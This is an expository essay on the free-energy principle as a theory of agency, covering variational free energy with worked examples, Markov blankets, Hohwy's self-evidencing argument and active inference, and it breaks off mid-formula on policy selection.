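# The free-energy principle as an account of what makes a system an agent

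## The question and the basic concepts

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that persist relate to their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. He later widened it to cover single cells, whole organisms and, on the broadest reading, anything with a lasting boundary. It interests philosophers partly because it bears on the old question of what makes a physical system an agent.

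The same type of physical equation can describe a stone, a thermostat, a bacterium and a person, because all four consist of matter whose state changes under forces and random disturbances. Most people would still say that the person acts and the stone does not, and they would hesitate over the thermostat and perhaps the bacterium. A theory of agency has to identify something in this shared description that distinguishes agents from other things, or explain why the distinction depends on who is making it.

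According to the free-energy principle, a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of the causes of its sensations and were gathering evidence for that model. The system is an agent when this model also covers the consequences of the system's actions.

Most of the words in that answer are technical, including "as if". In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains the phrase as a mathematical equivalence, meaning that one can read the equations for the activity inside the system as equations for inference. He grants that this equivalence can be interpreted in several ways, and much of the argument about agency depends on which interpretation to accept.

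### Perception as inference

The oldest part of the account concerns perception. Many different scenes can cast the same pattern of light on the retina, and the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz saw in the 1860s that the image alone does not determine the scene. He concluded that perception draws on prior knowledge through unconscious inference. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy (2026), in *The self-evidencing agent*, traces this idea back further, to al Haytham and Kant. Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, gave the idea a modern statistical form and proposed that the sensory cortex perceives and learns by minimising a quantity called free energy. A year later Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, added action, arguing that a system can also lower its free energy by changing how it samples its environment. By 2010 Friston was applying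 the principle to every self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment, including the brain.

The 2005 paper treats perception as the problem of inferring the causes of sensory input, such as the position of a lamp or the shape of a cup. Predicting an image from its causes is easy in principle, since the objects, the light and the position of the eye determine it, but inferring the causes from the image may have no unique solution. When a cup stands in front of a book, for example, no operation on the image will recover the hidden part of the cover. A perceiver therefore needs a model of how causes produce sensations, as well as expectations about which causes are likely.

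A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations, o, and their hidden causes, s, written p(o, s). Friston insists that "model" has no other meaning in this literature, so a model need not be a picture or a set of sentences. Any generative model splits into a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each cause before the observation, and a likelihood, p(o | s), which gives the probability of the observation if that cause is present.

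### Surprisal, model evidence and free energy

Suppose someone looks out of the window in the morning, sees a wet pavement and wonders whether it rained overnight. The prior probability of rain is 0.3. The pavement will be wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not, since street cleaners or a leaking pipe might have wetted it. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each cause after the observation:

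p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

The probability of rain and a wet pavement is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of a wet pavement without rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Their sum, p(o) = 0.41, is the total probability of a wet pavement under the model. Statisticians call this the model evidence, because an observation supports a model more strongly when it is more probable under that model. The posterior probability of rain is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.659.

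Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the same number, so higher evidence means lower surprisal. Here it is −ln 0.41 = 0.892 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the observation, and it has nothing to do with a feeling of surprise. In a desert town where the prior probability of rain is 0.02, the same wet pavement would have a probability of only 0.214 and a surprisal of 1.54 nats.

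Here the evidence took one addition. It takes a sum over every possible combination of hidden causes, however, and with thirty yes-or-no causes that sum has more than a billion terms. No brain could work through it at every glance. Variational free energy offers a way round. Instead of computing the exact posterior, one takes a belief q(s), meaning any probability distribution over the hidden causes, chosen for its convenient form, and scores it:

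F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q is the average over the hidden causes, weighted by the belief. The formula contains the belief and the generative model but not p(o). For someone who sees the wet pavement and gives rain a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.27) + 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.14), or about 0.945 nats.

Two rearrangements show what the score measures. Since p(o, s) equals p(s | o) p(o), free energy is also

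F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal. The difference between free energy and surprisal measures how far the belief is from the Bayesian posterior. In the example it is 0.945 − 0.892 = 0.053 nats. Adjusting the belief to lower free energy moves the belief towards the posterior, even if nothing in the system calculates that posterior.

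For the other rearrangement one writes p(o, s) as p(o | s) p(s), which gives

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

or complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the belief, so that it is at best zero and usually negative. The two pull against each other, as four possible beliefs about the rain show.

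| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Gap above surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the prior) | 0 | −1.158 | 1.158 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | −0.857 | 0.945 | 0.053 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0.273 | −0.619 | 0.892 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.963 | −0.181 | 1.144 | 0.252 |

An observer who ignores the pavement and stays at 0.3 has zero complexity but accounts for the observation badly. One who moves to 0.95 accounts for it best of the four, but moves further from the prior than the evidence warrants and scores nearly as poorly. The posterior strikes the best balance between accounting for the observation and staying close to the prior.

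In the first rearrangement, the belief q appears only in the divergence term, so perception can close the gap between free energy and surprisal but cannot change surprisal itself. Learning can reduce surprisal by changing the model. If experience raised the prior for rain to 0.5, a wet pavement would have a probability of 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.598. Action can reduce surprisal by changing the observation. Under the original model, a dry pavement has a probability of 0.59 and a surprisal of 0.528, so the observer could reduce surprisal by mopping the pavement dry. Shivering is a more natural example, if one supposes that an animal's model gives high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees and low probability to anything else. Friston calls this kind of action active inference. For choices about the future, the theory adds a separate score, expected free energy.

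The name "free energy" often causes confusion. It comes from another way of writing the formula, as an expected energy, −E_q[ln p(o, s)], minus the entropy of the belief, which has the same form as the free energy of thermodynamics. The physicist Richard Feynman introduced the variational quantity to make hard integrals in quantum physics tractable, and statisticians later adopted it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that variational and thermodynamic free energy are different quantities. The entropy in variational free energy measures how spread out a belief about the outside world is, while thermodynamic entropy concerns the physical states of the system itself. The two entropies can move in opposite directions, since minimising variational free energy favours a more spread-out belief while usually reducing the entropy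 of the system's internal states. A system with low variational free energy has sensations that fit its model, but it may still use a lot of fuel. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, call it the "evidence lower bound", and try to maximise it.

### The Markov blanket and the four kinds of state

The person at the window has an obvious inside and outside, but other systems may not, so a general theory needs a way to define the boundary. Friston uses the Markov blanket for this.

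The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for use with networks of variables. Suppose that low air pressure makes rain more likely, that rain and a lawn sprinkler can each wet the pavement, and that wet pavement makes pedestrians slip. The Markov blanket of "rain" consists of its direct causes (air pressure), its direct effects (wet pavement) and the other direct causes of those effects (the sprinkler). Someone who already knows these three learns nothing more about rain from hearing that a pedestrian slipped. The sprinkler must be included because it is another possible explanation for the wet pavement. If the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler ran all night makes rain less probable.

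Two sets of variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third set C when p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) p(B | C). *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) explains this as meaning that once C is known, A provides no further information about B. A Markov blanket is a set C that makes the inside and outside of a system conditionally independent. The two can still be related, but only through the blanket.

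Pearl used the blanket as a reasoning tool, to tell which variables one may ignore. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, used it to mark out physical things. He reasoned that most physical influences are short-range. If distant parts of the world do not affect each other directly, whatever lies between them forms a blanket, so blankets should occur almost everywhere. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, think the mathematics alone cannot justify using blankets to mark out physical things.

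Friston's standard example is a single cell. He divides the cell and its surroundings into four kinds of state, according to which kinds can influence which. In the simplest version, from Friston and colleagues, four of the possible influences are missing.

| Kind of state | In a single cell | Receives no direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External | the surroundings of the cell | internal states |
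| Sensory | the surface of the membrane | internal states |
| Active | actin filaments, the protein fibres beneath the membrane | external states |
| Internal | the chemistry of the interior | external states |

Sensory and active states together form the blanket. When a white blood cell crawls through tissue, for example, molecules outside bind to its membrane and alter the chemistry inside. This makes filaments grow and push the membrane forward, so the cell moves and its membrane meets different molecules. The inside and outside influence each other continually, but only through the membrane and the filaments. The interior is therefore in the same position as the person at the window, with access to an observation but not to its hidden cause.

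Beliefs also enter the physics here. Each state of the membrane corresponds to a probability distribution over what lies outside and to a most likely internal state. We can pair the two and treat the internal state as representing the distribution, much as the height of a column of mercury represents a temperature. The q in the free-energy formula is then a belief that the internal states encode. Friston also claims that the internal states of anything that persists will change the way such beliefs should. That claim is more contested, and it does not follow from the fact that the two can be paired.

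Some things have no blanket. Friston's example in 2013 was a candle flame, whose gas streams away from its surface so fast that no pattern among its molecules lasts long enough to separate an inside from an outside. A stone does have a blanket, because its outer layer stands between its interior and the air, and proponents of the principle readily apply it to rocks. Since a bacterium and a stone both have blankets, the difference between them has to come from the condition that an agent's model must cover the consequences of its own actions.

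The blanket also doesn't settle which side of it the agent is on. Friston and colleagues point out that the arrangement is symmetrical, so one could call the surroundings "internal" and the cell "external" and describe the environment as tracking the cell. Usage varies even among those who agree on the side. Friston's term "particle" covers both the internal states and the blanket, so a cell's membrane is part of the cell. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering treatment, uses "agent" for the internal states alone, which would leave a robot's sensors and motors outside the agent that uses them. Hohwy equates the agent with its internal model. These differences matter because a theory that is supposed to identify agents should specify what belongs to one.

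### Self-evidencing

The term that now sums up this whole picture, "self-evidencing", also comes from Hohwy. *The self-evidencing brain* (Hohwy, 2016) borrows it from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who used it for a common pattern of explanation. When a footprint appears in the snow beneath a window, the best explanation is a burglar, and the footprint is in turn the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless unless someone suggests that hoaxers made the print, in which case independent evidence is needed. Hohwy proposes that the brain's model explains its sensory input in the same way, and that the input is evidence for the model. The brain keeps that evidence coming by perceiving and acting so as to keep surprisal low, which means that if the agent is the model, it is collecting evidence for its own existence.

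### A principle and the theories that apply it

Defenders of the free-energy principle say that no experiment could show the principle itself to be wrong. Friston and colleagues compare it with the principle of least action in physics, from which one can derive the path of a ball once the forces on it are known, although knowing the principle is not enough to know how to throw. In their view, many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist, whereas they start by assuming existence and ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" The result is mathematics about things that meet a certain definition, and observation can only test whether a given system meets it.

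Experiments can test process theories, which are proposals about how a particular system carries out the inference. To state one, a researcher must commit to a specific generative model, and Friston and colleagues accept that this commitment is falsifiable.

The best-known process theory is predictive coding. In its simplest form the belief is a single best guess, φ, and all the uncertainty follows bell curves. Apart from a constant, free energy then reduces to two squared errors:

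F = (o − φ)² / 2σ² + (φ − m)² / 2τ²

Here m is the most likely value under the prior, and σ² and τ² are the variances of the observation and of the prior. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and reads 26 on a thermometer with a variance of 1. Free energy is lowest when the guess φ is 24.8 degrees. Each error divided by its variance is then 1.2, and the two cancel because they act on φ in opposite directions. A circuit that repeatedly adjusts φ to reduce the weighted errors will settle at this value without explicitly using Bayes' theorem.

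Friston proposed in 2005 that the cortex does this in layers. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, lower areas send back whatever the predictions missed, and each level adjusts until the errors are as small as possible. Some of the consequences can be measured. Connections running down the hierarchy should modulate the activity of their targets, while connections running up should drive it. The brain's electrical response to a repeated stimulus should shrink as the stimulus becomes predictable and recover when an unexpected one appears. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, showed how a network of very simple elements could perform the computation, with rules for changing connection strengths that resemble those known from real neurons.

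None of this tests the principle. According to Friston, predictive coding follows from the principle only with three simplifying approximations, so evidence that the cortex works in some other way would count against the approximations and not the principle. Hohwy accepts that such evidence neither supports nor undermines the principle. He distinguishes a "low road", on which researchers examine phenomena one by one to see how many predictive processing explains, from a "high road", which argues from what it is to exist at all. He takes the high road, and considers the empirical case for the process theories promising but inconclusive.

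This division of labour limits what we can learn about agency from the mathematics alone. No observation of a stone or a bacterium could refute the mathematics, and for the same reason we can't tell from it whether a bacterium's model includes the effects of its own swimming. To find that out, someone has to propose a particular model for the bacterium and check it against the bacterium's behaviour.

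## The view that whatever persists gathers evidence for itself

On the broadest reading of the free-energy principle, a bacterium gathers evidence for a model of itself just by persisting, and needs no special organ or ability to do so. In *Every body’s gotta eat*, Nave (2022) quotes Friston's claim that one can derive "everything of interest about life and the universe" from what it means to exist. Friston starts from physics and derives equations that can be read as inference, while Hohwy reaches much the same conclusion from the concept of existence, with very little mathematics.

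### From a boundary to two independent sides

Friston starts from a very general description of change. If x is the complete state of a thing and its surroundings at one moment, then

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The flow, f, is the direction and speed at which the state would move without randomness. The fluctuations, ω, stand for the many small influences that are too fast to follow one by one. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues choose it because one can derive quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from it, and they want an account of inference that is consistent with physics.

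The next step divides x into external states η, blanket states b and internal states μ. Friston requires sparse coupling between them, which means that some of the possible influences are missing. The inside and the outside never affect each other directly, and separate fluctuations act on each:

dη/dt = f_η(η, b) + ω_η

dμ/dt = f_μ(μ, b) + ω_μ

The blanket needs both sensory and active states because a single blanket state influenced directly by both the inside and the outside would make the two dependent once its value was known. In the same way, once someone has seen the wet pavement, news about the sprinkler changes the probability of rain. Friston therefore lets the outside act directly only on sensory states and the inside only on active states, which keeps the inside and outside independent given the blanket.

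Friston and colleagues treat this absence of direct influence as a "necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist". By "exist" they mean only that one can tell the thing apart from everything else, a much weaker condition than being alive.

### Probabilities of states and probabilities of paths

Independence is a relation between probabilities, so the argument works only if the probability distribution lasts as long as the thing does. Most distributions do not last. When a drop of ink falls into a glass of water, the probability of finding ink at any spot changes from one second to the next, and a boundary that depended on those probabilities might exist only for an instant.

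Friston's papers of 2013 and 2019 avoid this by assuming a steady state, in which the system keeps moving but the probability of finding it in each state stays the same. Suppose an animal's temperature stays near 37 degrees. When it strays, it returns at a rate of half the deviation per hour, while random disturbances of strength Γ = 0.02 (in squared degrees per hour) keep pushing it away. Together, these give a bell curve of temperatures with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. A temperature of 37.4 then has 2 nats more surprisal than 37, and a temperature of 38 has 12.5 nats more. The speed of return equals the slope of the surprisal multiplied by Γ. At 37.4 the slope is 10 nats per degree, and 10 × 0.02 gives 0.2 degrees per hour, which is half the deviation of 0.4.

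We can therefore describe the animal's recovery as movement toward states of lower surprisal. The same description fits a marble settling in a bowl of oil, so it tells us little about life by itself. The flow at a steady state generally also includes circulation among states of equal surprisal. A beating heart, for example, repeats the same cycle without settling at any point in it. Physicists call this a nonequilibrium steady state, because the probabilities stay constant although the system never comes to rest.

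A steady state is a strong assumption. A growing embryo does not return to the states it occupied last week, so it is hard to say what its steady state would be. Even in a system with a steady state, circulation can make the inside and outside dependent when neither directly influences the other. Friston and colleagues add constraints on the circulation to prevent this, and critics have offered counterexamples to the derivation.

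Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, drop the steady state and assign probabilities to paths, which are whole histories of the system over some interval. Given a path's starting point, the only uncertainty about it comes from random fluctuations, whose statistics do not change. The surprisal of a path then depends on how far it departs from the flow. In the simplest case, if an animal's temperature stays at 37.4 for an hour when it should have been falling, its path has 0.5 nats more surprisal than the path of undisturbed return. For an hour at 38, the difference is about 3.1 nats. The most likely path is the one without disturbances. Friston and colleagues call it the path of least action, after the principle in mechanics, and say that one can interpret such paths as the preferred trajectories that characterise a system.

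This version does not require a system to return to earlier states, so growth is no longer an obstacle in principle. Independence is also easier to establish. If no part of the flow depends on both internal and external states, the internal and external paths are independent given the path of the blanket, without any constraint on circulation. This version still assumes that the flow stays the same throughout the interval, so the mathematics covers fairly short periods, and slower changes such as learning need separate treatment.

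### From independence to inference

Each path of the blanket now corresponds to a most likely internal path and a posterior distribution over external paths, p(η | b). Friston pairs that internal path with that distribution, as he does with the states of a cell.

In a hypothetical cell, when the receptors have an activity of 10, the most likely sugar concentration outside is 8 and the most likely level of some enzyme inside is 20. When the activity is 15, the two figures are 12 and 30. A biologist who knew this could divide the enzyme level by 2.5 to estimate the sugar concentration. No part of the cell has to do the division or use the result.

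The pairing fails if the enzyme stays at 20 whatever the receptors do, because a single internal state would then go with many different beliefs. The path paper therefore makes the pairing conditional on the map from blanket paths to most likely internal paths being injective, meaning that two different blanket paths never share an internal path. For linear systems, Friston and colleagues cite an exact condition from earlier work. For nonlinear systems, they point out that paths form a space with infinitely many dimensions and that many maps between such spaces are injective. This is a reason to expect the pairing to be common, but it does not show that any particular cell or stone has it.

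Definition 1 of the paper makes the condition a requirement. It defines a particle as a partition with at least one internal state, in which the internal paths of least action encode a distribution over external paths. In symbols, q_μ(η) = p(η | b) when μ is the most likely internal path given b. This is stricter than Friston's usual sense of "particle", which covers anything with internal states and a blanket. The cell with the constant enzyme level has a boundary, but it would not be a particle under this definition if its interior consisted only of the enzyme.

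For anything that meets the definition, Friston and colleagues prove what they call the variational free energy lemma. The internal path that is most likely, given the blanket, is also the one with the lowest variational free energy:

arg min −ln p(μ | b) = arg min F(b, μ)

Here "arg min" stands for the internal path μ at which the expression is smallest, and the free energy is

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(b, μ)

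The divergence is again the gap between the belief and the exact posterior. The other term is now the surprisal of the particle's own path, blanket and interior together. For a given blanket path, the most likely internal path minimizes that surprisal by definition. It also makes the divergence zero, because Definition 1 pairs it with the exact posterior. The same path therefore minimizes the sum of the two terms, which is the free energy. Free energy can then replace surprisal in the interior's equation of motion, which becomes a descent on free energy of the kind that statisticians use to fit beliefs to data.

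The proof is short because the definition already makes the divergence zero, so the lemma does not show a poor belief improving until it becomes a good one. Friston and colleagues openly call the principle "(almost) tautological" in their introductory paper. Once the boundary and the pairing are in place, the lemma justifies describing and simulating the interior with the equations of inference. In the path paper, Friston and colleagues add that nobody outside can observe an internal path, so one can only say that the interior looks as if it infers what lies beyond the blanket.

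### Things that act

Because of this limit on observation, Definition 2 separates active particles, which have at least one active state, from inert particles, which have none. If a particle's interior never affects its boundary, no outsider can check whether the interior encodes beliefs. Friston and colleagues give the inside of a black hole as an example. They confine their claims to active particles and think this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind.

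The restriction excludes less than it might seem to. Friston and colleagues also apply the lemma to inert particles, and find that the equations for the interior match a generalised version of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft from noisy radar readings. But an observer has no way of seeing this in an inert particle. Definition 2 therefore limits what anyone can claim about inert things, and leaves open whether something like inference happens in them. A system can also count as active by doing very little. The inside of a warm stone heats the surface, which heats the air. If one treats the layer just beneath the surface as the active states, the stone meets Definition 2, though it would still need an interior that encodes beliefs about the air to meet Definition 1.

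Definition 3 concerns conservative particles, which are active particles whose internal and blanket states all follow paths of least action. This happens when the random fluctuations acting on the particle itself are vanishingly small. In a large object such as a thrown ball, the random motion of individual molecules averages out, and Friston and colleagues suggest that one could regard all macroscopic particles as conservative.

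The definition brings action into the account. A conservative particle's actions depend entirely on the path of its sensory states, so they carry no information about the outside that its sensations lack. The lemma then applies to active paths as well as internal ones. Action cannot change the complexity part of free energy, which compares two beliefs. It can reduce free energy only by improving accuracy, which it does by bringing about the sensations that the internal states predict. Friston and colleagues compare the result to a thermostat. From the same assumption, they derive expected free energy, the score for future courses of action.

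Friston and colleagues also use conservative particles to answer the worry that a Markov blanket looks the same from both sides. They say that the surroundings of a conservative particle are still subject to random fluctuations and will not show the same purposeful behaviour. This answer works only if the surroundings are noisier than the particle.

The internal path of a conservative particle is always the most likely one, so the belief it encodes is always the exact Bayesian posterior. Oddly, this means that the particle can never draw a worse conclusion than its evidence supports. It can still be mistaken, like someone who sees a wet pavement and infers rain when a pipe has burst. But people and animals seem to reason badly from their evidence all the time, and a theory of agency ought to leave room for that.

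### Hohwy's argument from existence

*Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* (Hohwy 2020) gives a version of the argument in which room for error is central. Hohwy begins by asking what happens when an organism stops existing. It decays or dissolves, and its matter disperses through all the states it could occupy. To exist is to keep returning to a limited set of states or others close by. If a system has innumerable possible states but tends to visit only states 17 to 21, an observer is unlikely to find it in state 87. The states it tends to visit define its model and have low surprisal under that model. Existing therefore involves keeping surprisal low, and so gathering evidence for the model.

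The argument so far applies to a stone as well as a cat, and it is hard to fault because "model" means little more here than the pattern of states in which the thing persists. The case for agency depends on the further premise that the system's states keep changing, so that a system that did nothing would eventually drift into states that destroy its boundary. Anything that exists must therefore be able to reverse this drift, and Hohwy concludes that existence in a changing environment entails "surprise-minimising agency".

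This premise is plausible for a cat, which soon dies if it stops drinking, but much less so for a stone, which lasts because its chemical bonds are strong and doesn't have to correct its state to survive. Hohwy limits his claim to self-organising systems and puts aside the debate over whether the principle also covers things like tornadoes. I think the argument is strongest for things that would fall apart if they stopped working to prevent it.

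A system also needs a way to keep surprisal low. To know which sensations are surprising, it would have to know its own model, and Hohwy points out that this would require averaging over an infinite number of copies of itself in all possible states. A finite system cannot do this, but it can adopt a belief and adjust it to lower free energy, which depends only on quantities available to it. In Hohwy's account, the belief starts as a rough approximation and gradually approaches the exact posterior, so its accuracy can vary. In the path paper, by contrast, the belief is exact wherever the internal states follow their most likely path.

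Hohwy needs the gap because he thinks that something counts as a model only if it can be misapplied. He imagines a system that has always responded "dog" to dogs and one day responds "dog" to a sheep. An observer could call this a mistake, or could decide that the system's concept was "dog or sheep" all along, and no list of the system's causal dispositions will settle which is right. A programmer who labelled the examples could settle it, but then the standard of correctness would be the programmer's. Hohwy argues that a self-evidencing system has its own standard, because the norms governing its inferences are conditions for its existence. He calls such a system self-supervised. His explicitly conditional case for the principle is that anyone who thinks a theory of mind must explain self-supervision has good reason to believe it.

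Existence may be too coarse a standard for this purpose. Mistaking a sheep for a dog is rarely fatal, and a system that gets along well with the concept "dog or sheep" would seem to have made no error. A defender could reply that small mismatches raise free energy long before they threaten survival. That standard is finer, but it depends on which model the system has, and the observer was unsure of that.

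The argument does not depend on experiments. Hohwy compares it to Kant's question about what makes perception possible, with existence in place of perception. His book *The self-evidencing agent* (MIT Press, February 2026) follows this a priori "high road" throughout. On the empirical "low road", prediction may be a skill that certain organisms evolved because it helped them survive. Hohwy says it makes no sense on the high road to suppose that only some organisms evolved self-evidencing, since the term describes any self-organising thing that exists. He grants that the argument is only as strong as each of its steps, and his 2020 paper allows that someone might challenge the analysis of existence it rests on.

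### The charge of circularity

Self-evidencing sounds circular, although the circle seemed harmless in the case of the footprint in the snow. The manuscript *Self-evidencing conscious experience and vicious circularity* quotes a passage in which Hempel himself defends such explanations, as long as they use the knowledge that an event took place without arguing in a circle from it. According to the manuscript, the circle becomes vicious when someone doubts the evidence. If a neighbour doubts that there was a footprint, replying that there must have been one because a burglar came does not help.

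A self-evidencing agent cannot get independent evidence in the usual sense, because everything it learns reaches it through the same blanket and it interprets all of it with the same model. Hohwy accepts this in *The self-evidencing brain*, and concedes that it leaves the mind secluded from the world and open to sceptical doubts. He still regards the circle as acceptable, because the brain can compare the input it predicted with the input it received. The world partly determines that input, so the prediction can fail. Malfunction and scepticism aside, he thinks that reducing the mismatch will bring the model closer to the truth.

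Action makes the charge harder to dismiss. A detective who plants a footprint gets evidence that fits his theory, and so does the observer who mops the wet pavement dry. If the observer then forgot the mopping and judged by the dry pavement alone, they would put the probability of overnight rain at about 0.05, although the mopping had no effect on whether it rained. Shivering is less objectionable because it warms the body and so makes the prediction true.

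In his book, Hohwy acknowledges that self-evidencing has a pragmatic, self-serving side and argues that this is consistent with accurate representation. He places agents between never being wrong and always being wrong. In the 2020 paper he explains that perception has to keep beliefs close to the evidence, since action would otherwise lack appropriate constraints. The mop example suggests that an agent's beliefs must also take account of what the agent has done. Definition 1 of the path paper guarantees this, because it pairs the internal path with a posterior that is conditional on the whole blanket, including the active states. Whether a real animal's beliefs meet this requirement depends on its model and cannot be inferred from its survival.

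### Agency by degrees

If everything that persists gathers evidence for itself, agency has no first appearance in the history of life and can only increase. Hohwy writes in the abstract of a book that "the more agents explain, the more they self-evidence", and applies this to what agents observe in themselves as well as in the world. According to Friston and colleagues, agents can also differ in how far ahead their models reach. They count chemotaxis, in which a cell moves along a chemical gradient, as a largely reflexive response with a short horizon, and curiosity as behaviour with a long one. Hohwy calls those at the human end of the scale "agents of volatility", who live in and exploit surroundings that change abruptly.

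Many biologists will find this continuity attractive because they do not have to say which ancestor of the cat was the first agent. Friston and colleagues agree that the principle "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology". They open one section with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's prediction that science would find life and mind "at least in rudimentary form, all through the universe".

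Friston and colleagues' own definitions support a narrower claim than Haldane's prediction. The claims in the path paper cover only things that have active states and whose interior encodes beliefs about the outside. Their introductory paper notes that the steady-state version applies straightforwardly only to things with more internal states than sensory ones, and more active states than sensory ones, which would exclude a thermostat described by one variable of each kind. The defensible form of the broad view is therefore that anything that persists, acts on its surroundings and has a sufficiently responsive interior has at least some rudiments of agency.

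Those rudiments may be very slight. In a simple control device, they are a correspondence between its internal state and outside conditions, and a tendency to bring its readings back to a set point. Friston and colleagues say this behaviour looks purposeful, but they connect agency more closely with "strange" particles, which have to infer their own actions as well as the world outside.

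## How acting and choosing become inference

Active inference treats moving and choosing as extensions of perception. A movement starts with a prediction of what the body will feel, and reflexes then move the body to fulfil that prediction. To choose, the system infers which course of action it is pursuing, using a model that assigns higher probability to better courses of action.

### Moving by predicting

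Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that when someone raises an arm, the motor cortex sends down a prediction of proprioceptive signals, which come from muscles and joints and carry information about the body's position. In the account most familiar from engineering, the brain instead works out which muscles must contract and sends them commands. The three researchers started from the puzzle of why the fibres that run from the motor cortex to the spinal cord resemble the modulating connections that carry predictions down the visual hierarchy, when a command ought to drive its target.

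*Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes how such a prediction becomes a movement. Nerve fibres carry signals about each muscle's length, and how fast it is changing, into the spinal cord. There the signals and the prediction act on the same neurons, one exciting them and the other inhibiting them, so they cancel if they match. Any difference activates a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. As the arm rises, the signals approach the prediction, and when they reach it no net force remains. The arrangement works like a thermostat whose set point the brain can move. "Prediction" here means what the brain's model implies about present sensations, so it need not be a forecast.

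Optimal control theory, the main rival account, uses two models. A forward model predicts the sensory results of a command, and an inverse model works out which command would reach a given goal. Active inference keeps only the forward model and leaves the inverse model's job to reflexes. One objection is that nerve signals travel too slowly for this kind of feedback to guide a movement. Parr and colleagues answer that the nervous system also represents velocities, accelerations and higher rates of change, which it can use to predict a short way ahead. They also connect active inference with ideomotor theory, according to which a strong enough expectation of a movement can produce it, as when people at a Ouija board move the pointer without meaning to.

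### Discounting the evidence of stillness

When the brain predicts a raised arm, the arm is still hanging, so signals from the muscles conflict with the prediction. *The Anatomy of Inference* points out that the brain could remove this error without moving the arm, by revising its prediction as it does in ordinary perception.

In the predictive-coding formula from earlier, the best guess depends heavily on the weighting. If the prior puts the arm at 90 degrees with a variance of 4, and signals from the muscles put it at 0 degrees with a variance of 1, the best guess is 18 degrees. The brain has then mostly abandoned the intended position before the arm moves. If the variance of the signals were 16 instead, the best guess would be 72 degrees, and a prediction close to the intended one would reach the spinal cord. Active inference therefore requires the brain to lower the precision (the inverse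 of the variance) of signals from the body when it starts a movement, which researchers call sensory attenuation.

In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) tested the idea by giving a simulated subject a brief prior belief that it was producing a force. Under strong attenuation, the subject produced the force it predicted. As they weakened the attenuation step by step, the movement shrank, falling to about half its full size when the belief and the sensations had equal precision. In their equations the weighted error also drives the muscle, so the weight has to be low but cannot be zero.

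A person who attenuates bodily signals will also be worse at noticing touches from outside. Brown and colleagues use attenuation to explain why people can't tickle themselves, and why people who try to reproduce a force press harder with their own finger than when they control a robot that does the pressing. Their simulation reproduced this force-matching illusion. When they removed the attenuation, the illusion vanished, and the simulated subject wrongly inferred that an outside force was opposing its own. People with schizophrenia show less of the illusion than others do, and some believe that someone else is controlling their actions.

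People with schizophrenia can still move, even though their attenuation is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that they compensate by holding their higher-level beliefs with greater precision. This would work because only the relative weight matters, but it makes the requirement harder to test. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, a review by Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), reports more direct evidence. The brain's response to an electrical pulse on a nerve in the arm shrinks before the muscles become active. In patients with Parkinson's disease who have trouble starting movements, it shrinks much less or not at all until they take their medication.

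The timing fits the theory well. But the response also shrinks when someone else moves the limb, when there is no intention for attenuation to protect. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* explains that optimal control theory also predicts attenuation, because a forward model can predict the consequences of a command and compare them with what the person feels. Brown and colleagues object that people also feel a touch less strongly when an experimenter applies it, even up to 400 milliseconds before they move, and a forward model could not have predicted that touch from the command. So attenuation seems to involve more than cancelling predicted sensations. Nobody has shown that movement requires attenuation.

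### Inferring one's own course of action

Reflexes can carry out a prediction, but they don't determine whether the model predicts a raised arm or a walk to the kitchen. In active inference, the system makes that choice by inferring which policy, π, it is pursuing, and then acts accordingly. The generative model includes the policy as a hidden cause alongside the states of the world.

Planning as inference is older than active inference. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, trace it to work by Hagai Attias in 2003. The simplest version assumes that the planner will reach its goal and infers which actions would explain that success. This can produce bad plans. Someone who assumes that they will be rich by next week may conclude that they are about to buy a lottery ticket, because winning is one of the few ways to get rich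 so fast. Nuijten and colleagues call this problem "optimistic inference". Scoring policies by expected free energy avoids it by predicting what each policy would lead to, including bad luck, before comparing that prediction with what the system prefers.

The probability of each policy is

q(π) = σ(ln p₀(π) − F(π) − G(π))

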